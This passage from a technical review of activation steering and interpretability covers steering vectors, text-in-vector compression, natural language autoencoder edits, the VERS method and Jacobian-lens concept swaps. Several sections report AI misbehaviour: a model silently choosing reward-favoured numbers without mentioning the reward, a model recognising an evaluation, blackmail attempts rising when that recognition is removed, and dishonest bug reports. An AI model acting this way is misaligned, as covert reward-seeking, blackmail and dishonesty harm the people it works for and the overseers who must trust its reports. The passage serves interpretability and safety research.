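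FLAS still scored 0.837 on unseen concepts with the smaller model when it took only one step, so part of its advantage over HyperSteer does not depend on a curved path. Two steps gave 0.970, three gave 1.015, and ten gave 1.020. With ten steps, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the later ones, with cosines below 0.25. The total push also varied widely between tokens, with an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 1 for a fixed vector.

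However, FLAS needs a separate block for each model and adds computation to every token. The tests used brief concepts derived from features of one Gemma model, a narrower range than people's actual requests, and an automatic judge evaluated the results. Strong steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the request, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests FLAS and HyperSteer for this damage.

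The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder is a third kind of tool for writing to the hidden state. It accepts any text, but it estimates a whole activation instead of producing a vector to add to one.

### Selecting what the model knows and telling it something new

A wedding vector makes GPT-2 XL more likely to use what it already knows about weddings, without adding new knowledge. Vectors for a tone such as joy or a disposition such as refusal work the same way. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that steering vectors can also change the output language or the model's tendency to flatter the user. In all these cases, the vector only has to make some behaviours more likely than others, because the model can already produce them.

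A new fact is different because the model cannot supply it from training. To convey that Sandra moved to the garden, the vector must specify both the name and the place. The fact should also affect the output only when it is relevant. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) points out that a fixed vector applies the same correction at every position, even though some corrections, such as expressing doubt, are useful only in certain places. Conditional instructions have the same problem. In early trials on GPT-2 XL, a vector built from an instruction to follow the word "goose" with a set phrase produced garbled text.

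A vector has plenty of room for a sentence in principle. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the upper bound for a vector of d numbers with b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens:

maximum number of tokens = d·b / log₂ V

For 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this comes to about 1,931 tokens. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) makes a similar calculation and adds that the usable amount depends on how well one system encodes the information and the other uses it.

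### How much text fits

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text one vector can hold in practice. They placed an adjustable vector in front of an unmodified model and used gradient descent to find values that made the model reproduce a given text, running a separate search for each text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book, with at least 99% of the tokens correct, but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

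The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by similar amounts, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. That is roughly 7% of the 65,536 bits in a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. The limit is therefore on how much information the vector can carry, and predictable text takes fewer bits per token because the model can guess much of it.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Progressive Cramming* that the 99% criterion is too lenient. It tests each token with the correct preceding text supplied. When the model had to generate the 1,568 tokens by itself, it got only 40% right on average, because the remaining errors tend to fall on the first tokens and cause errors in the text that follows. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and continued only while the model could reproduce all of it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438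 tokens on average without error, or 1,697 when the researchers confined the search to 256 dimensions.

These vectors enter at the bottom of the model, where word embeddings do. A vector added at a middle layer can also hold a complete text, at least a short one. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Adding one vector at a single middle layer, only at the first position, recovered sentences almost perfectly, scoring over 99 on a 0-to-100 scale of text overlap. Vectors added to the embeddings reached only 34, even when applied at every position.

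### Whether the model can use it

A vector can let a model reproduce a text without helping the model understand it. Tarasov and colleagues put a text's vector in front of the full text and gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that required choosing the right continuation. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, with the model writing its own answers, accuracy dropped to almost zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage came from the values that the search had found.

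They then blocked the model's attention to the vector in certain layers. Doing this in the first several layers restored the accuracy on the continuation questions but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Searches for the same text with different learning rates ended at vectors nearly at right angles to each other. The vectors seem to trigger a recitation without encoding the text's meaning in a form the model can use elsewhere.

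Ryu, Piao and Kim (2026), in *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size*, use such recitation. For each fact in a long document, they run up to 60 optimisation steps to find a vector that makes the model write out the original sentence after a prompt such as "Recall the fact about Sandra". They add the vector to the output of one layer's MLP in the middle of the model. When a question arrives, a search index selects the relevant entries, the model recites the stored sentences, and the software puts them into an ordinary prompt, so the model answers from text and the vector serves only as storage.

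For documents of 128,000 to 2 million tokens, this gave correct answers to 48 of 55 questions about a single fact but only 11 of 32 that required combining two facts. Most of the identified failures on the two-fact questions occurred because the index selected the wrong entries or the model failed to combine sentences it had recited. The evidence for the longest documents is thin, with only 12 single-fact questions at 2 million tokens. The three models together answered 8 of them correctly.

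These results don't rule out a vector that conveys a fact in usable form, because the searches rewarded only recitation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who trained a writer to translate factual statements into "fact encodings" that changed a model's stored knowledge when added to its activations. The attention cache has more room for longer or more detailed content.

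## Editing the description and writing the change back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into text and text back into activations, so someone can change a few words of a description and turn that change into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to test whether their NLA's readings are connected to what the model does next. The same steps also provide a way to control a model by rewriting a description of its hidden state.

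### The sequence

Take the activation h of one token, at the layer the NLA reads.

1. The verbalizer writes a description z of h.
2. A person or a program changes some of the words, which gives a second description z′.
3. The reconstructor turns both texts into vectors, R(z) and R(z′).
4. Subtracting one from the other gives the edit direction, Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
5. Software adds Δ at the same token and layer like any other steering vector, rescaled to a chosen injection strength α.

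The model then carries on from the changed activation.

Replacing h with R(z′) would lose anything that the description did not convey or the reconstructor could not rebuild. In the earlier example of an NLA with an FVE of 0.70, reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.91 with the originals, or an angle of about 24 degrees. Replacing the activation would therefore turn it by about that much even if nobody had edited the description.

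Adding the difference avoids this, as we can see by rearranging the sum before any rescaling:

h + R(z′) − R(z) = R(z′) + (h − R(z))

The last bracket is everything the reconstruction missed, and it stays in the activation. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel. This cancellation should also limit the harm from confabulation, because an invented name that the editor doesn't change appears in both texts and affects both vectors similarly.

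Researchers who edit activations with sparse autoencoders use the same rule, which *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls a residual-preserving edit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that under this rule, an edit that changes nothing returns the original activation exactly, but other edits can still produce a state the model would never reach on its own.

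The rescaling in step 5 removes part of the advantage, because changing one word then shifts the hidden state as much as rewriting the whole description does. The experimenter has to find a suitable α by trial and error.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The first demonstration used a request for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found that the model already represents possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's hidden state at the line break also mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, along with made-up fragments of verse.

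Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every part of the description related to the rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They added the resulting vector only at the line break. At α = 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

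Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the overall success rate at roughly half. Some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be partly because "mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit pushed the model to break the form the user had asked for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other causes: the plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it badly.

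They also tried replacing the activation at the line break with R(z′), scaled to the length of h. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. The tests used different models as well as different layers, so they do not prove that the layer made the difference.

The choice of layer plausibly affects whether an edit works. When a token is edited at one layer, the layers below have already stored its keys and values, and the old plan can still reach later tokens through them. The layer matters for reading too. The baseline NLA of Bazzani and Mossing named concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, where it was trained.

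The rhyme experiment shows that an edit at one token can change a word the model writes several tokens later. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made "mouse" more likely in general without changing a plan.

### From "reward" to "penalty"

The second demonstration was designed to avoid this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions, however, mentioned the reward for even numbers and a possible alignment test, and suggested that the model was still choosing between odd and even.

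Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the ">" that closes the reward code, where the descriptions mentioned the reward most clearly. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token, averaged the edit over them, added the resulting vector at that token and let the model answer. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The vector made odd answers much more frequent, and more so than a random vector did, while every answer was still a number.

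The edit changed a statement about what happens to even numbers, and the model switched to odd ones. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not contain the answer. Making the word "penalty" more likely in the output would not have caused that switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld read the result more cautiously. The vector may carry the edit's content much as a prompt would, and the model may respond as if it had read that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state at the ">" does influence the answer, but it could as easily be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs as a belief. A simpler possibility is that the vector only weakened the reward information. The model gives odd numbers anyway when no reward is mentioned,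 so this would have the same effect as turning the reward into a penalty. The random vector does not rule this out, since a random direction would be unlikely to weaken that information in particular.

The behaviour is fragile. The share of even answers depended on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and numerical details of the forward pass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

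Both demonstrations follow the full sequence, and the model pauses while the translators run. The reward edit used five descriptions of up to about 500 tokens each to change a single-number answer. This is fast enough for testing a hypothesis about a model, but far too slow to repeat at every token of a long answer.

### Editing the next step of an argument

In *VERS* (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer), Vitenko (2026) asked whether edited descriptions can change how a model reasons over thousands of tokens. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often stop to check it in paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait" or "But". Many of these checks leave the answer unchanged. Vitenko trained an NLA on layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and used it to steer the model away from such checks.

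The NLA's descriptions end with a paragraph that predicts the text that comes next. Vitenko's program replaces this paragraph with fixed wording and keeps the rest of the description. The *continue edit* predicts an ordinary next step, such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The *doubt edit* predicts "Wait, let me double-check that."

In one geometry problem, for example, the model had calculated an area as 624 and found that the problem gave it as 288. The description of the next paragraph break correctly mentioned a contradiction but also quoted a sentence the model had never written. It predicted that the model would next raise the possibility of a miscalculation. The continue edit replaced that prediction with the next step of a derivation.

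Vitenko first tested single edits at two paragraph breaks in each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph starting with "Wait". At each break, the verbalizer described the activation, the program edited the description, and software added the difference once, at an injection strength of 0.25. The model then wrote 60 more tokens. The table gives the share of continuations in which the next paragraph opened with doubt.

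| Paragraph that originally followed | No edit | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction of its wording, and the random vector had little effect. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to live editing as a repeatable procedure, because it reads the current state, edits the text, writes the change back and lets the model go on, at 400 different places. The effects were partial, and after the continue edit the model still expressed doubt in about three quarters of the cases where it had been about to. Raising the strength did not solve this, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show whether the meaning of the edit mattered.

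The edits worked even though this NLA translates reasoning poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 on activations from reasoning compared with 0.63 on web text and chat. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions would have discarded most of their variation. Adding only the difference made by the edit preserved that variation.

### One direction for every question

For longer tests, Vitenko combined many edits into a single steering vector. They all came from one correct solution to a competition problem, at the 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph began with a word or phrase of doubt. If δᵢ is the difference between the edited and original reconstructions at break i, then

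N = Σᵢ (δᵢ/‖δᵢ‖), rescaled to length 1

When the model works on a new question, VERS adds N to the hidden state at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens, at an injection strength of 1. The verbalizer and the reconstructor do not run during generation, so VERS adds the same vector at every break without reading the hidden state there.

On all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, VERS reduced the number of generated tokens by 45.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points from 90.3%. Vitenko ran further controls on 997 GSM8K questions that the model reliably solves and on 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark:

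| Method | GSM8K subset: tokens saved | GSM8K subset: accuracy | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Averaged activations | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Prompt asking for concise solutions | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −18.9% to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and a negative saving means a longer answer. The random vectors had the same length as N and were applied at the same places, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the savings. The second row shows a steering vector made without an NLA, by subtracting average activations before "Wait" paragraphs from average activations before ordinary ones.

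The prompt saves nearly as many tokens as VERS on easy questions and needs no access to the hidden state. On the 322 remaining GSM8K questions, which are harder for this model, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points. VERS saved more tokens on these questions but left accuracy about the same.

VERS does more than suppress words of doubt. In a separate test with 150 questions, N and the vector of averaged activations each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but N shortened the typical reasoning by 55%, while the averaged vector shortened it by only 27%. On another set of 400 MATH problems, forbidding the doubt words at the same paragraph breaks saved 24.8%, compared with 32.2% for VERS. In one example, the model responded to the ban by checking its work in Chinese, which a count of English words misses.

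### Where the effect goes

Vitenko found no sign that repeated steering makes the model break down. An answer contains about 36 steered paragraph breaks, and each changed activation leaves keys and values in the attention cache. These could add up and damage the model, in which case the shorter answers might just be a symptom. But in an earlier test that steered at every break, the vector removed 99–100% of paragraph openings that expressed doubt, from the first paragraphs through the fiftieth, and repetition did not increase.

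A more direct test used 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all. Vitenko ran each finished answer through the model twice, once with the vector added at the same places and once without, and compared the probability of every token. For tokens right after a steered break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. The vector could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and the probability changed by less than 20% for 99.1% of them.

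Each injection therefore acts almost entirely on how the next paragraph begins. After that, the effect persists through the text itself, because a paragraph that begins with "Therefore" tends to continue as a conclusion. By contrast, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues detected injected concepts a whole turn later through the cache alone. Vitenko suggests that the cached edits may not accumulate because steered breaks make up only about 3–5% of tokens.

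### Larger models and harder problems

Training an NLA for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko tried to reuse the small model's vector. Both models read the same text, and ordinary regression finds the matrix W that best predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. The new vector is WN, rescaled to length 1. Vitenko tuned the injection strength separately for each model.

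| Qwen3 model | 400 MATH problems: tokens saved | Accuracy | 128 competition problems: tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Sending random vectors through the same matrices made the answers longer, so the savings come from N. The larger models already solve 98–99% of these MATH problems, which makes it hard to tell whether steering harms their reasoning. On the harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

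The reading half of the NLA transferred less well. When activations from the 8B and 30B models were mapped into the small model's space, the FVE was only 0.33 to 0.39. The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had read, and only weakly reflected how the larger model's continuation would differ. An edit made on one model can therefore be useful on another model whose activations the same NLA describes poorly.

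Fine-tuning can also move the steered style into the weights. After Vitenko fine-tuned the 8B model on its own shortest correct steered solutions, the model wrote 33.2% fewer tokens on new MATH problems with no vector added, but scored 0.85 points lower. Fine-tuning on its shortest unsteered solutions barely reduced the token count.

The losses on hard problems may come from removing checks that the model needs. On MATH, the loss rose from zero at the easiest of five levels to 8.2 points at the hardest. The solution that supplied N included a useful check, which caught the wrong area of 624. However, steering has other side effects, and Vitenko's tests do not separate them. At full steering strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

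Vitenko tried to spare the useful checks. In 1,000 unsteered solutions, he forced the model to answer before and after each check. Of these checks, 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 41% left a right answer unchanged. A vector built only from the checks that left a right answer unchanged was almost identical to one built from the checks that corrected a wrong answer, with a cosine of at least 0.98.

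A linear classifier could partly predict from the activation when a useful check was about to start, so Vitenko used it to switch the steering off at those moments. This preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and it saved fewer tokens, 20.1% instead of 29.5%. Useful checks follow only about one paragraph break in 200, so most of the classifier's alarms were false. A fully live version of the method would use the verbalizer to decide when to steer, but these attempts did not.

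### How much the wording matters

Opposite edits did not have roughly opposite effects, which suggests that the reconstructor does not translate meaning precisely. Vitenko built a second vector from the same 35 places using the doubt edit, but it did not make the model doubt more at any of three strengths. Reversing N worked far better, raising the number of doubting paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2 at a strength of 0.25. The two vectors built from text were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.02. One likely reason is that the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 places, so the doubt edit added little.

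The phrasing of the edit also affects the vector's direction. Five paraphrases of the continue edit gave vectors with an average cosine of 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees. With the phrasing fixed, vectors built from different solutions and numbers of paragraph breaks had cosines between 0.93 and 0.999. The replacement text evidently affects the direction more than the activations that the verbalizer describes do.

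This makes it unclear whether the reading step is needed. Vitenko did not test whether passing generic hand-written text straight to the reconstructor would work as well, for instance one passage about continuing and another about checking. If it did, the reconstructor would be converting text into a vector, as HyperSteer does, and the results would provide little evidence about editing a description of the model's current state.

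An informal experiment suggests that text from other sources may cause problems. Lin and Chanin (2026), writing on Neuronpedia, took labels that other models had written for features of a sparse autoencoder and passed them through an NLA's reconstructor. The resulting vectors almost always matched the features' own directions very poorly. Lin and Chanin suspect the comparison is flawed, because a feature's direction is not a whole activation. They also compared single reconstructions, whereas subtracting one reconstruction from another would remove any offset they share. Vitenko proposes a direct test that uses only the reconstructor to build the steering vector from hand-written texts.

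## Replacing a concept in the middle of a computation

Suppose someone asks a language model what currency is used in the country where Kyoto is. The answer, "yen", depends on the country being Japan, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. If the model works out "Japan" on the way to its answer, "Japan" is an *unspoken intermediate result*.

If we find "Japan" in the middle layers when a model names the currency used in Kyoto, there are two possible explanations. The model may have used Japan to look up the currency, or it may have linked Kyoto directly to the yen, with "Japan" becoming active as a by-product. To test this, we can replace "Japan" with "Mexico" in the hidden state and let the model continue. If it answers "peso", a later step probably used the replaced concept. If it still answers "yen", it either found the answer another way or represents the country in a form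 that the replacement missed. This test is stricter than changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a rhyme, because the word we insert is different from the word we expect in the output.

### Adding a missing step

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, added intermediate results that GPT-2 had apparently failed to recall. GPT-2 could complete "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of" and could name the largest coral reef. But it did badly on "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", which combines the two steps. They therefore injected the name of the reef:

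a* = a + τ Σᵢ wᵢ

Here a is the output of attention at one layer, wᵢ is the output matrix's row for the i-th token of "The Great Barrier Reef", and τ sets the strength of the injection. The layer adds a* to the residual stream as usual, so the injection works like a steering vector but needs no example texts or training. In the smaller of two GPT-2 models, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

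They then tried every layer and a range of strengths on two sets of questions. The table gives the average change in the probability of the right answer at the best setting.

| Model | 106 hand-written questions | 1,000 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +45% | +424% |
| GPT-2 Large | +68% | +204% |

These gains are relative. On the generated questions, the smaller model initially gave the right answer an average probability of less than 0.1%, so even a fivefold increase leaves that answer very unlikely. Some individual gains were more useful. Injecting "Mount Everest" into a question about the location of the world's highest peak raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%. The averages leave out extreme values, and Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the best settings using the same questions they report results on, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller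 on new questions.

As a control, they injected common words unrelated to the question. These usually lowered the probability of the right answer slightly, although in GPT-2 Large they raised it by 4–18% on the generated questions. The content of the injection therefore matters, but the control does not show that the injection supplied a missing step. "Great Barrier Reef" could make "Australia" more likely by association, and they did not test words that are related to the answer but are not the missing step. The method also requires someone to know the missing fact in advance.

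### Finding directions by their effect on later output

The logit lens reads the hidden state using only the output matrix W, which suits the end of the model, so the lens becomes unreliable in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find suitable directions for each layer.

Suppose we add a small vector δ to hₗ,ₜ, the activation of token t after layer l. The final activation of that token, or of a later token t′, then changes by approximately

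(∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ) δ

The bracket is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and it depends on the text. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" might favour the word "eight", while in a story it might favour "web". Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of an earlier and a later token within each passage:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ], with t′ ≥ t

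Averaging plays down effects that are specific to one text. It leaves the general tendency of a direction to make the model say a certain word, now or later. The reading is then

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W·LN(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The row of WJₗ for token v is a direction jᵥ in layer l. This direction is useful for writing as well as reading, because adding jᵥ to the residual stream makes the model more likely to output v.

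*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why a concept's effect on later tokens matters. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although the next word could be almost anything. A method based only on the next token would give "basketball" little weight, but the Jacobian lens also counts its effect on the rest of the text. According to Nanda, versions of the lens restricted to a single token were only slightly better than the logit lens.

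Directions from the Jacobian lens also have stronger effects than directions from the logit lens, the kind that Sakarvadia and colleagues injected. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens direction for the intermediate result changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens direction.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of the vectors jᵥ can rebuild any activation. To separate out a meaningful part, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the *J-space* as the set of all sums

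Σᵥ cᵥ jᵥ, with every cᵥ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

where k is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the sum of this kind that lies closest to it, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

At any one token, about 25 vectors are active above chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. *Variance* measures the size of the numbers, and *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, warns against treating it as a share of the model's information or of its dimensions. The vectors also overlap in meaning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were visible at any point across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

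The lens gives meaningful readings from about 38% to 92% of the way up the model. Below this range the readings are mostly noise, and above it they show the next token. The early layers might hold concepts that the lens cannot read, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the lower boundary without it. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation also changed gradually. From about 38% upwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The boundary therefore seems to reflect a real change in the model's processing, although this test does not rule out that the layers below it hold concepts the model could put into words.

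Readings within this range often show the successive results of a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first in one layer, then 42 first several layers later, and finally the answer, 49, first near the top of the model. Sonnet 4.5 could also work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and the readings showed "nine" and then "seven".

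### Swapping one concept for another

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues write the activation in terms of the two concepts' lens vectors and exchange the coefficients:

h = c₁j₁ + c₂j₂ + r becomes h* = c₂j₁ + c₁j₂ + r

The remainder r is at right angles to both vectors and stays the same. Rearranging shows that the swap is a form of steering:

h* = h + (c₁ − c₂)(j₂ − j₁)

The swap moves the hidden state in the direction from the old concept to the new one, by an amount that depends on how much more active the old concept was than the new one. If neither concept is active, the swap changes almost nothing. The software repeats the swap at every token and across a range of layers.

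Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" was visible in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate result with a random alternative of the same type. They counted a trial as a success only if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's most likely next token, which happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

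Swaps of the intermediate result, such as "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model still had a step to carry out. If the vector for "ant" already pointed partly towards "6", the swap would insert the answer directly, and both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

Three further examples did not involve recalling facts:

- Sonnet 4.5 continued a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light" at the start of the line, it wrote "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well, so the model had chosen that word to fit the planned ending.
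- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".
- In a game with two options, the model had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. Exchanging the vectors for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases.

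### Which part of the activation matters

A concept's lens vector might have a strong effect only because the method selects directions that affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging differences between activations. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped concepts using one part at a time.

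They did this in two tests. In the first, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the second, it answered two-step questions. The last column gives the results when the software also kept the concept's J-space coefficients at their original values, so later layers couldn't restore the new concept to the J-space.

| Test | Lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
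|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: new item in top five | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question: new answer ranked first | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space component carried only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it accounted for most of the effect. The first result is less surprising because the lens finds directions that make the model output a word, and the first test required the model to output the swapped word. In the second test, the inserted concept and the expected answer were different words, so the result is better evidence that the model computes with the same directions it uses to name a concept.

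### What a swap shows that a reading does not

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Replacing one concept with another tests whether the original concept affects the computation or is only a by-product. The result can depend on the task.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped its internal representation of each passage's language for that of another language, such as Spanish for French. When they asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in the hidden state during all these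 tasks, so reading the state alone would have suggested that they all used the representation, although only some depended on it.

In another test, the model needed the length of a line of text, either to decide where to break the next line or to answer a question about the length. When it only had to break the line, no length appeared in the readings, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties had no effect. When asked for the length, it answered 46 without the replacement and 65 with it. The replacement also changed its answer from F to S when it had to give only the first letter of the number. The model evidently had the information in every case but moved it into the J-space only when the task required it to.

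A single swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. After replacing "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. This suggests that these lookups use a shared representation of the country. The model's weights are consistent with this account. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads seems to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Switching off 1% of the heads in these layers, chosen for this role, changed the predicted next token only 5% of the time, compared with 2% for random heads, but reduced the rate at which the model could name an injected concept from 54% to 9%.

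### Removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Accuracy on two-step questions fell, in some cases to almost zero, depending on how many layers they did this in. Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in a passage, but it fell well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and completing analogies. Its performance on school mathematics fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

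Removing a concept can have different effects at different layers. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe in their commentary, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier middle layers barely affected the model's answers when it had to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. The model seems to need an earlier representation of a word in order to avoid saying it.

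Targeted removal can also test why a model behaves well. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words. The model then mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, though apparently not the main one, since it still refused in most cases. Nanda is more cautious, because removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words. What the model writes affects what it does next, so the change in behaviour may have come partly through the text.

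In another removal experiment, Gurnee and colleagues first trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. On a second test of deception, removing the vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

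### Where swaps fail

The test with France and China was part of a larger set covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Overall, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words.

Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active in the lens. One reason is that the size of the change in the swap formula depends on c₁ − c₂. The activity itself may be weak because the model handles small numbers without using the J-space, or because it represents them there with directions that differ from the lens vectors for "three" or "seven". The model may therefore still use an intermediate result even when a swap fails.

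The lens handles multi-token concepts badly and does not show how concepts relate to one another. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has connected the number to the legs. Nanda adds that errors in the vectors matter more for writing than for reading. Removing an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept behind, and adding a large multiple of it also adds a large error.

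### Outside commentary and replications

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which specialised processes work separately and share a small amount of information through a common workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the J-space but also several differences:

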